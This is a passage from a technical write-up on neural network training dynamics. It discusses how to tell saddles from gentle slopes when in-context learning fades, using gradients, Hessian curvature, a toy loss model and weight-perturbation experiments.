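| Curvature in the direction of departure | Usually negative | Not negative | Can have either sign |
| Shrinking the component that later grows | Can delay the loss of the ability indefinitely | The component stays small until noise pushes the weights out | Delays it by at most the time already spent growing |
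| A small push in the direction of departure | The network leaves sooner | The network returns | The network moves further down the slope |

The gradient has to come from the whole training set or a very large sample, because the noise in small batches can hide a small average. The mathematical model that Singh and colleagues built to explain fading in-context learning shows why this matters. Its loss has the form

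(E1 + μ)E2 + κ‖a‖²‖d‖².

E1 is the error of the in-context mechanism, and E2 is the error of the mechanism that replaces it. The vectors a and d each belong to only one mechanism, and the κ term makes them compete. The mechanisms share two other vectors, which help determine E1 and E2. The offset μ gives the later mechanism an eventual advantage.

When the in-context mechanism is complete and d is zero, the slope of this loss with respect to d is μ times the slope of E2, which is not zero. This point is therefore not a saddle, yet the model still reproduces the rise and fall of in-context learning. If μ is zero, the loss at this point is already zero, so the ability persists.

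Curvature adds information about the direction in which training leaves a plateau. In Sahasrabudhe's transformer, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian was slightly negative on the plateau and became positive once training converged. Successive weight changes on the plateau pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.04, which rose to about 0.8 when the loss dropped. This network was gaining an ability, but the same measurements would work for one that is fading.

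Negative curvature alone does not show that a network is at a saddle. In the two-weight network, the loss curves downward along the path of training until the product of the weights reaches a third of its target, well after the weights have left the saddle. Some saddles also have no negative curvature, such as the one at zero in deeper networks.

Changing the initial scale, the test suggested earlier for transient ridge, rescales all the weights of a transformer, which can also change which solutions it visits. A more precise test is to save the network while it has the ability, shrink only the component that later grows, and resume training.

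In the noisy matrix example, the weaker mode has a strength of about 1.5 × 10^-4 at time 5. Making it a thousand times weaker delays the second jump by 6.9 time units, from 13.1 to 20.0. On a gentle slope, even resetting the component to zero would delay the network only by the time it had already spent growing that component.

Perturbing the weights tests for both stable and unstable directions. If we lower the stronger mode from 3.1 to 2.8 at time 5, it returns to within 0.03 of its target in about 0.4 units of time. If we instead raise the weaker mode to 0.01, it reaches half strength at time 8.9 rather than 13.1. The recovery shows only that some directions are stable, and a local minimum has stable directions too. The early departure after the second perturbation rules out a minimum that would have pulled the weights back.

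In a large network, a random push to the weights will mostly miss a single escape direction, so the push should follow either the Hessian eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue or the change in weights observed as the ability fades. Adding noise throughout training is a poor substitute, since larger steps and the smallest batches lengthened the plateau in Sahasrabudhe's experiments.

Some of these tests do not require training from scratch. For example, researchers could measure the gradient and curvature near the transient ridge solution using the model checkpoints that Carroll and colleagues saved during training. Testing the effect of the initialization scale would require new runs.
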